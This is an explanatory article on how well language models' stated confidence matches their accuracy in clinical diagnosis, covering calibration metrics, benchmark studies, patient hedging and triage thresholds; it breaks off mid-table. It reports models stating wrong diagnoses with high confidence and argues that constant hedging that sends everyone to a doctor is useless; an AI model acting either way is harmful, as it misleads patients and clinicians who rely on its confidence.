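# Calibrated expression of uncertainty by language models on clinical reasoning tasks

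## What calibration means when the answer is a diagnosis

Large language models now answer questions about symptoms from patients and doctors. An answer gives a diagnosis and expresses some degree of confidence in it, either as a number or through the choice of words. Researchers who study calibration compare that confidence with how often the diagnoses are right, mostly using short written cases whose correct diagnosis they already know.

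In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old man tells a chatbot that his stomach has hurt since yesterday, the pain has moved from around his navel to the lower right, and he has no appetite. The chatbot could reply, "You have appendicitis. Go to an emergency department now." Or it could reply, "This may well be appendicitis, though other conditions can cause the same pain. Go to an emergency department now." Both replies give the same diagnosis and advice, but the first expresses more certainty about the diagnosis.

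Whether the flat or the hedged reply is better calibrated depends on how many of the people who send this message have appendicitis. If 60 in 100 do, the hedged reply fits the evidence and the flat one misleads the other 40. If the man adds that a scan has shown an inflamed appendix, the share rises to 98 in 100. The flat reply is then better, because the hedged one casts doubt on a diagnosis that the scan has nearly settled. The outcome of his own case can't show which reply was better calibrated, because a 60% chance means that 60 in 100 such patients have appendicitis and 40 don't.

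Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. They also count constant hedging as a calibration failure, since readers learn nothing from doubt that accompanies every answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) turns the same idea into a five-point scale. False certainty in an ambiguous case earns 1 point, and a generic "please consult a doctor" earns 2. A reply earns 3 by naming the source of doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, and 4 by expressing confidence in proportion to the evidence. On that scale, the hedged reply to the man with stomach pain is better than the flat one but still incomplete, because it leaves out the other possible conditions and what would distinguish them.

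*Confidence* is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, to its answer being right. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if that confidence is too high or too low overall. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "maybe" or "I think", and can appear in the patient's message or the model's reply. A *vignette* is a short written case used as a test item. A *differential diagnosis* is the list of conditions that remain plausible, ideally with a probability for each. For the man with stomach pain, the list might be appendicitis 60%, a stomach infection 20%, a kidney stone 10%, and everything else 10%.

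### Measuring it

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. The usual measures therefore start from $N$ answers, where answer $i$ has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

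Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap within each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

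The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

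$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

The confident-error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and carry confidence at or above a set threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{CER}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,y_i = 0 \text{ and } p_i \ge \tau\,]$$

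The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) use this measure, which they call the "Unsafe Confident Error Rate". They reason that a wrong answer in medicine does the most harm when it is stated confidently.

A second invented example illustrates the formulas. A model diagnoses 200 cases. Its stated confidence is 90% for 100 of them, and it gets 80 of those right. Its stated confidence is 60% for the other 100, and it gets 60 right.

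For ECE, the 90% group has a gap of 0.10 and the 60% group has none. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the answers at 90% contribute 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 17. The answers at 60% contribute 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24. Dividing the total of 41 by the 200 answers gives a score of 0.205.

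AUROC compares each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 80 × 40 = 3,200 of them. Another 80 × 20 + 60 × 40 = 4,000 are ties, and each counts as half, which adds 2,000. AUROC is 5,200 / 8,400, or about 0.62.

With the threshold at 0.90, the confident errors are the 20 wrong answers in the 90% group, so the rate is 20 / 200 = 0.10.

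Keeping the same 200 diagnoses and changing only the stated confidence shows how differently the four measures respond.

| Stated confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Confident-error rate (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the example) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 80% and 60% (matches accuracy) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0 |
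| 100% and 70% (ten points higher) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The row with 70% throughout has a perfect ECE, yet a patient or doctor could not use the confidence to tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. But adding ten points to the confidence of every answer increases overconfidence and leaves AUROC unchanged at 0.62. The Brier score responds to both faults, but the differences are small, and the score alone is not enough to tell which fault caused them.

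ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If the 60% group had 70 right answers instead of 60, it would be underconfident by ten points, while the other group would be overconfident by ten. ECE would be 0.10 with two bins but zero with all 200 answers in one bin, because the two errors would cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

The confident-error rate is the share of all answers that are both confident and wrong, whereas *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the error rate among answers given at least 90% probability. By the paper's measure, JEV 1.13 made 15 errors in 877 answers (1.7%) and Kev 4B made 6 in 199 (3.0%), so Kev 4B's high-confidence answers were less reliable. But as a share of all 1,273 answers, Kev 4B's confident errors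 were 0.5%, compared with 1.2% for JEV 1.13, largely because Kev 4B seldom gave an answer 90% probability. Its Brier score of 0.173 was the worst of the six models compared.

These calculations are easy, and a benchmark that already marks answers right or wrong needs only a confidence value for each answer. But developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

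### Why exam questions are a weak test

Most calibration figures for medicine come from multiple-choice exams. Two common sources are MedQA, drawn from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, point out that such benchmarks assume the correct answer is among the options and the case contains the information needed to reach it, though both assumptions often fail in medicine. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) likewise finds that medical benchmarks have largely assumed complete information.

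The right confidence changes when the correct answer is guaranteed to be among the options. Suppose an exam question describes the man with stomach pain and offers four options: appendicitis, a kidney stone, gallstones and a heart attack. In the invented differential above, appendicitis had a 60% chance and a kidney stone 10%, and the other two are close to impossible. Since one of the four must be correct, the chance of appendicitis rises to 60 / 70, or 86%. A model that states 86% is well calibrated on the exam, but if it tells the man himself 86% based on the same symptoms, it overstates his chance of appendicitis by 26 percentage points.

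Exam questions also encourage models to commit to an answer by supplying enough facts to reach one. An exam writer usually includes the detail that decides between the candidate diagnoses, because a question without it would be unfair, but a patient doesn't know which detail that is. Marking encourages commitment too, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on an argument by Kalai and colleagues, argue that this rewards confident guessing in training as well as in testing.

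Several groups have tested models on multiple-choice questions after removing the correct answer from the options. In the simplest version, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. Guo and colleagues, who cite a loss of up to 38% in performance from this kind of substitution on MedQA, made a similar change to three benchmarks and tested 17 models. On difficult published cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%, and otherwise both picked a wrong diagnosis.

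Tahermazandarani and colleagues also recorded confidence, on 500 MedMCQA questions. On the original questions, GPT-5 looked well calibrated, with 82.8% accuracy, 80.9% average confidence, an ECE of 0.040 and a confident-error rate of 3.4% at a threshold of 0.8. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19.2% of cases, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Its average confidence fell to 69.1% and its confident-error rate rose to 18.6%. GPT-4o chose the new option in 38.2% of cases, but its confident-error rate was 42.8% because its confidence hardly changed. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers more often than GPT-4o, but with less confidence. A test that counted only abstentions (refusals to commit to a diagnosis) would have ranked GPT-4o higher, while the confident-error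 rate ranks GPT-5 higher.

These experiments also have a weakness, because deleting an option removes no information from the case. If the symptoms clearly pointed to a diagnosis before, they still do, so "insufficient information" is a poor description of a problem whose answer is just missing from the list. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that the wording matters. GPT-5.2's rate fell from about 50% with "None of the above" to 25% when the same option read "I don't know". They interpret the fall as reluctance to admit uncertainty, but it could also reflect, at least in part, that "I don't know" is the less accurate reply for a model that has worked out the missing diagnosis. Separating the two explanations requires removing facts from the case.

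Even so, the results show that a good score on ordinary questions does not carry over to questions with a missing or unknowable answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the 1,373 items of MetaMedQA, a MedQA variant that includes such questions. Overall accuracy was 84.9%, average confidence 91.2%, ECE 0.062, Brier score 0.112 and AUROC 0.819. These figures are respectable, and the ECE is about equal to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, as happens when a model is consistently overconfident. GPT-5.5 did much less well on the items that mattered most for knowing its limits, identifying 67.8% of the questions with a missing answer and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones.

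### Final diagnoses and differentials

In a real consultation, a doctor starts reasoning before there is enough information to make a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail et al., *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested how 21 models handle this stage. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Their developers have all since released better models.

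The cases were 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference that publishes teaching cases with answer keys. Each vignette unfolds in steps, and the model can still see earlier steps as it proceeds. It reads the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results, and answers questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous reasoning. The questions are "select all that apply", and a response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Medical students scored the responses. Rao and colleagues ran every vignette three times on every model, with web search disabled and optional reasoning settings off, for a total of 16,254 responses.

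The models did best on final diagnoses and worst on differentials. According to Mass General Brigham, whose researchers led the study, all the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the pertinent information. On differentials, models often failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 80% of the questions. Newer models and those built for step-by-step reasoning scored higher overall, but the gap between the two tasks remained.

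The 21 models had overall accuracy between 0.81 and 0.90, and the study's regression estimates that accuracy was only about 0.21 higher on final-diagnosis items than on differential items. These figures are compatible with an 80% failure rate on differentials only if they give credit for partly correct lists. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 17% of the time. A failed differential may therefore have just one condition too many or too few, and does not necessarily mean that the model had fixed on a single disease.

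The study's headline score, PrIME-LLM, also needs careful interpretation. A model's accuracy on the five types of question is plotted as a five-sided figure, and the score is that figure's area as a share of the largest possible area. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than in raw accuracy. Much of the extra spread comes from how the score is calculated. A model with the same accuracy on all five types scores the square of that accuracy, so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

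Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their differentials, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Marc Succi, one of the researchers, said in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) that the models were "much stronger at final diagnosis than at maintaining a broad, uncertain differential". This interpretation is plausible, and it would matter for calibration, because a model that drops live alternatives must assign their probability to the diagnoses it keeps. But the study did not measure confidence and had no clinicians for comparison. It shows that models handled the open stage of a case less well than the closed one, and that a benchmark of final answers would have missed this. A different kind of test is needed to determine whether the models were also overconfident at the open stage.

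### What such a test needs

A test of calibrated diagnosis has four parts. One is the varied text, a set of versions of the same case that differ in a controlled way, either in how the patient describes the symptoms or in which facts the message includes. For example, the man with stomach pain might write "I think the pain moved", or he might not mention that it moved.

The test also needs a target behaviour for each version. In some versions the stated probability should fall, and in others it should stay the same or the model should ask a question before naming a diagnosis.

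The next step is to measure the model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model for a number, compute one from its internal probabilities, or infer its confidence from the wording of the reply. These methods can give different results for the same answer.

The last part is the reference label, the answer or confidence level against which the researcher scores the model. Rao and colleagues used cases that unfolded in steps, with an answer key, which is enough to mark a diagnosis right or wrong. The key for the man with stomach pain would contain "appendicitis" but not the 60%, and asking physicians for that figure adds their own calibration errors.

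## What a calibrated answer looks like at each level of certainty

A test writer who changes "the pain moved" to "I think the pain moved" has to decide beforehand how much the model's confidence should fall. The right amount depends on what the patient is unsure about, and on whether "I think" expresses doubt at all.

### What the patient is unsure about

Suppose the man with stomach pain writes, "I think it might be appendicitis, but I'm probably overreacting. The pain moved to my lower right side last night." "I think" and "might" qualify his guess at the diagnosis, and "probably" qualifies his worry, but he reports the movement of the pain without a hedge. That movement is the strongest evidence for appendicitis in the message, so a model would be wrong to lower its confidence because he sounds unsure.

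"I think the pain moved" is different because it casts doubt on whether the symptom occurred, which makes any diagnosis that depends on it less likely.

A hedge can also concern severity. When the man says "It's maybe a seven out of ten," he is sure that he is in pain but unsure how much. His uncertainty should change the model's confidence only when severity helps to distinguish the possible diagnoses. Severity does help with a sudden headache, because an extremely severe onset suggests bleeding around the brain.

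The patient's own guess at the diagnosis is mostly a conclusion from symptoms he has already listed, so treating it as extra evidence would count those symptoms twice. The model should have nearly the same confidence in appendicitis whether he writes "maybe it's appendicitis" or "it's definitely appendicitis", if the rest of the message is the same. The exception is a guess based on something he left out, such as an earlier kidney stone that felt just like this. The model can find out by asking why he suspects that condition.

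A parent's worry can be weak evidence of serious illness. *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern*, a study of sepsis diagnosis in children, found that the odds of a confirmed or probable bacterial infection were 1.47 times as high when a parent was concerned, after adjustment for other factors. The link between parents' concern and sepsis within 48 hours was weaker and may have been due to chance, but concern from nurses and doctors did predict sepsis. An odds ratio of 1.47 would raise a 20% probability to about 27% at most. A model could therefore reasonably become slightly more confident in a serious diagnosis when a parent is worried, but a large increase in confidence would be an error.

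### Stylistic and informative hedges

People also hedge when they have no doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research on why they do this. The reasons include politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, and wanting to avoid blame if a claim turns out to be wrong. A patient writing to a doctor could have either motive.

Listeners have to work out whether a hedge expresses doubt or tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop insomnia, and "possibly" deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, but all the participants considered deafness worse. Only 17.4% thought the doctor said "possibly" out of tact for insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. Participants who heard tact also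 thought the doctor had a higher probability in mind. For deafness, the figure they thought fit best averaged 74%, compared with 55% among those who heard doubt. The experiment tested only a doctor's hedges, but a patient's "possibly" is open to the same two readings. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also cite a study of American English in which 39% of probability words softened a remark rather than expressing likelihood.

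A *stylistic hedge* is a manner of speaking and carries no information about the illness. An *informative hedge* signals real doubt about whether a symptom or fact is present. The same phrase can be either, so a list of hedging phrases cannot separate the two. A hedge is informative if patients who have the symptom use the phrase at a different rate from patients who don't.

An invented example shows how much weight a model should give an informative hedge, such as a patient's "maybe". A patient has a 20% chance of an illness before the model asks about a symptom. The symptom occurs in 80% of people with the illness and 20% of those without it. Patients who have the symptom answer "definitely" 50% of the time, "maybe" 40% and "no" 10%. Patients who don't have it answer "definitely" 5% of the time, "maybe" 30% and "no" 65%.

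The calculation starts with how often ill and well people say "maybe". An ill person can say it with the symptom (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) or without it (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), which adds up to 0.38. For a well person, the total is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.32. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting probability, or prior, of 20%:

$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{"maybe"}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.38}{0.2 \times 0.38 + 0.8 \times 0.32} = \frac{0.076}{0.332} \approx 0.23$$

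The same steps give the other two results.

| Patient's answer | Share of ill people who give it | Share of well people who give it | Probability of illness after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" | 41% | 14% | 42% |
| "Maybe" | 38% | 32% | 23% |
| "No" | 21% | 54% | 9% |

The probability would be 50% if the symptom were certainly present and 6% if it were certainly absent. An answer of "definitely" gives a probability below 50% because a few people without the symptom also give that answer.

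Replacing "definitely" with "maybe" should lower the model's confidence in the illness from 42% to 23%. "Maybe" is still weak evidence for the illness, because the original probability was 20%. The model should therefore be 3 percentage points more confident than if the patient had never mentioned the symptom, assuming that silence is uninformative.

Now suppose 30% of patients, with or without the symptom, add "I guess" to whatever they say. The share who say "definitely, I guess" is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 among those with the symptom and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 among those without. Both shares have shrunk by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still 10 to 1, the probability of illness is still 42%, and a calibrated model ignores the "I guess".

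In real messages, it is often unclear whether a hedge expresses doubt or is just a habit of speech. If a "maybe" is equally likely to be real doubt or the habit of someone who would otherwise have said "definitely", the right probability is halfway between 23% and 42%, or about 33%. A test that expects hedging to leave the probability unchanged therefore needs hedges that are recognisably stylistic. Added details can remove the doubt, as in "I think the pain moved. At lunch it was around my navel, and by evening it was only on the lower right."

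The answer rates in the example are invented. Dictionary definitions could not supply real ones, since Ulmer and colleagues report that people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Finding the real rates requires recordings of patients whose diagnoses doctors later established.

Such recordings exist for seizures. *Feasibility of using an automated analysis of formulation effort* (Pevy, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared how 45 patients described their first seizure to a neurologist. Of the 45, 21 had epilepsy and 24 had dissociative seizures, which can look like epilepsy but have a psychological cause. Hesitations such as "erm" were much more common in the epilepsy group, with a median of 9 compared with 2 in the dissociative group. Words such as "sort of" and "might" showed no significant difference between the groups. The sample is too small to rule out a modest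 difference, but adding these words to a classifier based on hesitations and repetitions lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 64.5%, a difference of two patients.

In these accounts, "might" looks like a stylistic hedge, but "erm" is evidence for epilepsy. Pevy and colleagues explain that patients with epilepsy struggle to describe exactly what the seizure was like. A listener who mistook their hesitation for doubt about the symptoms might lower the probability of epilepsy when it should rise.

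In *The EpiLing-Tool*, Opp, Kreul and colleagues (2025) turned observations of this kind into a one-page checklist. A patient's effort to describe the seizure counts towards epilepsy, and sweeping statements such as "I can't remember anything" count towards dissociative seizures. Clinicians applied it to recordings of 21 children and teenagers, and their ratings were correct 89.0% of the time for epilepsy and 86.9% for dissociative seizures. The checklist also covers physical signs such as a bitten tongue, so these figures don't measure only how patients talk. But they do suggest that for some conditions, test writers who change how the patient talks also change the evidence, which makes seizures a poor choice for a test of stylistic hedges.

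### The target for each kind of message

Doubt about a symptom calls for a different reply depending on whether the patient can resolve it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, worked with physicians to write 119 principles for good medical answers, and their scheme sorts health questions into three classes of uncertainty:

- *Sufficient information* means that the question contains the details needed for safe and effective guidance.
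- *Reducible uncertainty* means that important details are missing or ambiguous, but follow-up questions could supply them.
- *Irreducible uncertainty* means that nobody can resolve the doubt remotely, because it takes an examination, a measurement, a test or an in-person assessment.

The uncertainty about the patient who said "maybe" in the Bayes example is reducible. A follow-up question that established whether the symptom was present would move the probability from 23% to either 50% or 6%. If the symptom was present, and no other question could separate the ill from the well, the remaining doubt would be irreducible and the patient would need a test.

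These classes apply to the guidance, which may be clear even when the diagnosis isn't. The man with stomach pain has given enough information for a safe reply, which is to go to an emergency department, so his message is sufficient by that standard. But appendicitis is still only 60% likely, and if further questions can't change that, the doubt about the diagnosis is irreducible. A test writer who uses the classes has to specify whether each label applies to the advice or to the diagnosis.

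HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing models, has labels similar to ClinAlign's but with a different meaning. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagree more when uncertainty is reducible, and they describe the irreducible class as genuine medical ambiguity. In ClinAlign, a broken wrist that needs an X-ray is irreducible, though there may be nothing medically ambiguous about it. Irreducible uncertainty can be defined to cover both meanings, as doubt that no further question in the conversation could remove.

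The table combines the three classes with the results from Bayes' rule. Its percentages are the invented ones for the man with stomach pain.

| Message | Confidence | Differential diagnosis | Question to ask | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence, plainly told ("A scan showed an inflamed appendix") | High (98%) | Short, with one leading diagnosis | None needed before naming the diagnosis | Emergency department now |
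| Clear evidence with stylistic hedges ("So, I guess, a scan showed an inflamed appendix") | The same 98% | The same | None | The same |
| Doubt about a key finding ("The pain may have moved, I'm not sure") | Below the 60% for a firm report, above the figure for a firm denial | Wider, with more weight on conditions that don't need the finding | "Where was the pain when it started, and where is it now?" | Unchanged unless the risk falls below the level that justifies a visit |
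| A missing finding (he doesn't say whether the pain moved) | An average of the figures with and without the finding | Wider | Whether the pain has moved | Safe advice now, and what would change it |
| Two diagnoses equally supported | Equal for both, so neither is above 50% | Both named, with equal weight | Whatever would separate them, if the patient can know it | Safe for both, with the more dangerous one deciding the urgency |
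| Doubt that only an examination can settle | 60%, however many more questions the model asks | The conditions that the examination would separate | None on that point | Which examination or test he needs, and how soon |
| Weak evidence told with great certainty ("It's definitely appendicitis", with a mild stomach ache) | Low | Broad | What he has noticed that makes him so sure | Based on the symptoms and the possible dangers |

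The second row is the target in experiments that change a patient's tone but not the facts. A model that never adjusts its confidence would get a perfect score on this row alone, so the test has to include other rows.

When a finding is missing, the probability of illness is the average of the probabilities with and without it, weighted by how common the finding is. In the Bayes example, 32% of all patients have the symptom, so the probability is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 6%, which gives the original 20%. If most people with the symptom would have mentioned it, a patient's silence is evidence that they don't have it, and the probability of illness should be lower.

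When two diagnoses have equal support, a calibrated answer can look unhelpfully weak. If appendicitis and a kidney stone each have a 45% chance, a calibrated model gives 45% to each. A reply that picks one and states 90% confidence will be wrong in 55% of such cases.

For irreducible uncertainty, Lyu and colleagues say the answer should state its limits, avoid a definitive diagnosis and offer a concrete, low-risk way to reduce the doubt. These are features of a good reply, but they don't determine how confident it should be. A model could meet all three while stating a probability of 30% or 80%, and only one of those might be calibrated.

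In the last row, the patient's tone is stronger than the evidence, which is the reverse of the problem with stylistic hedges. However certain the patient sounds, the report can't be stronger evidence of illness than the symptom itself. In the Bayes example, even if the model could be sure the patient had the symptom, the probability of illness would rise only to 50%, because one in five well people also has it.

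### Why confidence and advice need separate marks

The advice column changes less than the confidence column because confidence depends on the evidence, while advice also depends on what happens if the diagnosis is wrong.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing.

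A simpler version gives a threshold for telling a patient to see a doctor. Suppose an unnecessary visit has a cost of 1 and a missed case has a cost of 50. If the probability of illness is $p$, staying at home has an expected cost of $50p$, and a visit has an expected cost of $1-p$. The visit is the better choice when

$$50p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%.$$

All three patients in the Bayes example are above this threshold, at 42%, 23% and 9%. The model should tell each of them to see a doctor, even though its confidence should fall by nearly half between "definitely" and "maybe". A test that scored only the advice could not distinguish a model that adjusts its confidence for the patient's doubt from one that does not. A scorer who expected the advice to weaken with the confidence would mark the correct reply wrong.

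The advice does change if a missed case is only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The threshold then rises to 1/11, or 9.1%, so the patient who said "no", with a probability of 8.9%, would no longer need a visit.

Doctors in England already work with a threshold of this kind. The suspected cancer guideline from NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, generally recommends an urgent referral or investigation when the risk that cancer is causing the symptoms is at least 3%, with a lower threshold for children and young people. Among adults at the 3% threshold, 97 in 100 don't have cancer, so a doctor can truthfully say "this is probably not cancer" while making an urgent referral. In the simple formula above, a 3% threshold would mean that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral. NICE's guideline group didn't use this formula. It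 wanted to improve diagnosis by setting the threshold below 5%, and settled on 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical drawbacks.

Lyu and colleagues also separate urgency from uncertainty. Their middle urgency level covers cases where the available information can't rule out a time-sensitive danger. The answer should include specific questions and list the warning signs that would call for urgent care. It can do this without claiming that the danger is likely.

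Confidence still matters when the advice stays the same, because the patient and the doctor have other decisions to make. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, point out that 20% and 90% probabilities of pneumonia can mean very different things to a clinician. Both patients may need to be seen, but the doctor might send the first for an X-ray and treat the second at once.

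### Whether low thresholds justify constant caution

A model that hedges every diagnosis and sends everyone to a doctor is useless, because patients get the same reply whatever they write. A developer might still think it the safest model if a 2% risk is enough to justify a visit, but the threshold argument also takes into account the downsides of unnecessary visits.

Suppose 2,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache. For 200 of them the chance of a serious illness is 10%, and for the other 1,800 it is 0.5%, so 20 people in the first group and 9 in the second are seriously ill. A missed case is again 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

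| Who the chatbot sends to a doctor | Unnecessary visits | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,971 | 0 | 1,971 |
| Nobody | 0 | 29 | 1,450 |
| Only the 200 at higher risk | 180 | 9 | 630 |

With these numbers, sending everyone to a doctor is even worse than sending nobody. The best policy is less than half as bad as either, but it requires a model that can distinguish a 10% risk from a 0.5% risk. So for a dangerous illness, the advice depends more on calibration at low probabilities than on the difference between 42% and 23%.

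The objection has some force even against the best policy, because all 200 people at higher risk get the same advice. The rest of the reply has to cover how likely the serious illness is, what else could explain the headache and what the doctor will need to check.

An accurate statement that a serious illness is unlikely may also lead someone who should see a doctor to stay at home. The model can keep the estimate accurate and give the reason for the visit: "This is probably not serious. But about 1 in 10 people with these symptoms have an illness that needs early treatment, so please see a doctor today." Overstating the risk might also get that person to a doctor, but it would cause needless alarm and make the stated probability useless for other decisions.

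## Rewriting the patient's message to sound more or less certain

To test whether a model responds to how sure a patient sounds, researchers rewrite the same message to sound more or less certain and compare the model's answers. The comparison isolates the effect of tone only if the medical facts stay the same. This is hard to guarantee, because hedging a symptom also weakens the evidence that the patient has it.

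### From one message to two

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 295 patient messages to sound uncertain. Of these, 195 came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, and 100 came from OncQA, a collection of cancer cases that pairs each patient's message with a short medical record. It left out the benchmark's exam-style cases, which are told in the third person and have no patient's voice to change.

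GPT-4o rewrote the patient's message. Its instructions were to make the patient sound slightly uncertain about the symptoms, keep the core question, and sparingly add hedges such as "I think", "maybe" and "a bit", with at most one or two per sentence.

These limits control the number of hedges but not where GPT-4o puts them. If the man with stomach pain also asked whether he should be worried, GPT-4o could hedge either that question or his statement that the pain moved. Only hedging the statement would weaken the evidence for appendicitis.

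In the example from the researchers' instructions, a woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes and asks, "Should I be worried?!" The rewrite hedges only her question, changing it to "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" In other messages, GPT-4o hedged symptoms, as its instructions asked. It changed one patient's "I have both diarrhea and constipation" to "I might have both". The 295 rewrites therefore mix stylistic hedges, which should not affect a calibrated model's confidence, with informative ones that should affect it.

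The next step is to check that the rewrite kept the facts. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Green Shielding*, where they rewrote real patients' questions as neutral case descriptions. One language model extracted the demographics, symptoms and test results from the original message, and another checked that the rewrite kept the core information. This method can catch a missing symptom but could easily miss an added "I think", because a list of symptoms may contain the same entry for "the pain moved" and "I think the pain moved".

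Gourabathina and colleagues relied on physicians instead, repeating their analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer to the original and the rewrite. They acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove the two versions are medically equivalent.

Finally, the physicians and the models answer the same questions. In this study there were three: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in to see a clinician, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience took part. Three of them read each version, and none read two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer to the original message served as the correct answer for every version. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer was used.

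### What hedging did to triage decisions

The full benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, each one version of a case, and 7,356 physician annotations. Besides the uncertain tone, it includes a "colorful" tone that adds words such as "really", and two rewrites that swap or remove the patient's gender. The five models are GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

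In cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the four types of rewrite, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Those averages include the gender rewrites, so the table also gives the changes for the uncertain tone alone. These figures are based on 172 cases for home management, 202 for visits and 193 for tests and referrals.

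| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral | Average, uncertain tone | Average, all four rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
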